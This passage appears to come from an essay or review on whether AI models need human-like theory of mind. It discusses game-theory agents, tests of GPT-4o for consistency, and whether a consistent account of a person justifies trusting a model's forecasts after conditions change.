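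Human-like reasoning may not be necessary for cooperation either. Qi and Vul, in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, note that agents in evolutionary game theory can behave strategically and even altruistically without attributing beliefs or desires to each other. They argue that this is because the games researchers usually study are too simple, and a good habit is enough when the game stays the same. In their simulated tournaments with varied games, agents with a theory of mind had a clear advantage.

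Muchovej and colleagues care about consistency for a similar reason. They are concerned about situations far from the training data. If a model applies one coherent theory everywhere, its success in familiar situations is a reason to trust it in new ones. A model that relies on unrelated habits may do well for months in Ana's kitchen and then fail when she moves house. Any self-consistent theory would therefore have passed their tests of GPT-4o, even one unlike a person's.

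A good track record is enough reason to trust a model's forecasts as long as the partner and the surroundings stay much the same. After a big change, past scores are a weaker guide. A consistent account then gives some reason for confidence, but not a strong one, because a model can be consistently wrong, like the small Qwen model that Xie and colleagues trained on hide-and-seek. Researchers could test how much consistency matters by scoring many models' forecasts before and after such a change and checking whether models with more consistent accounts lose less accuracy.
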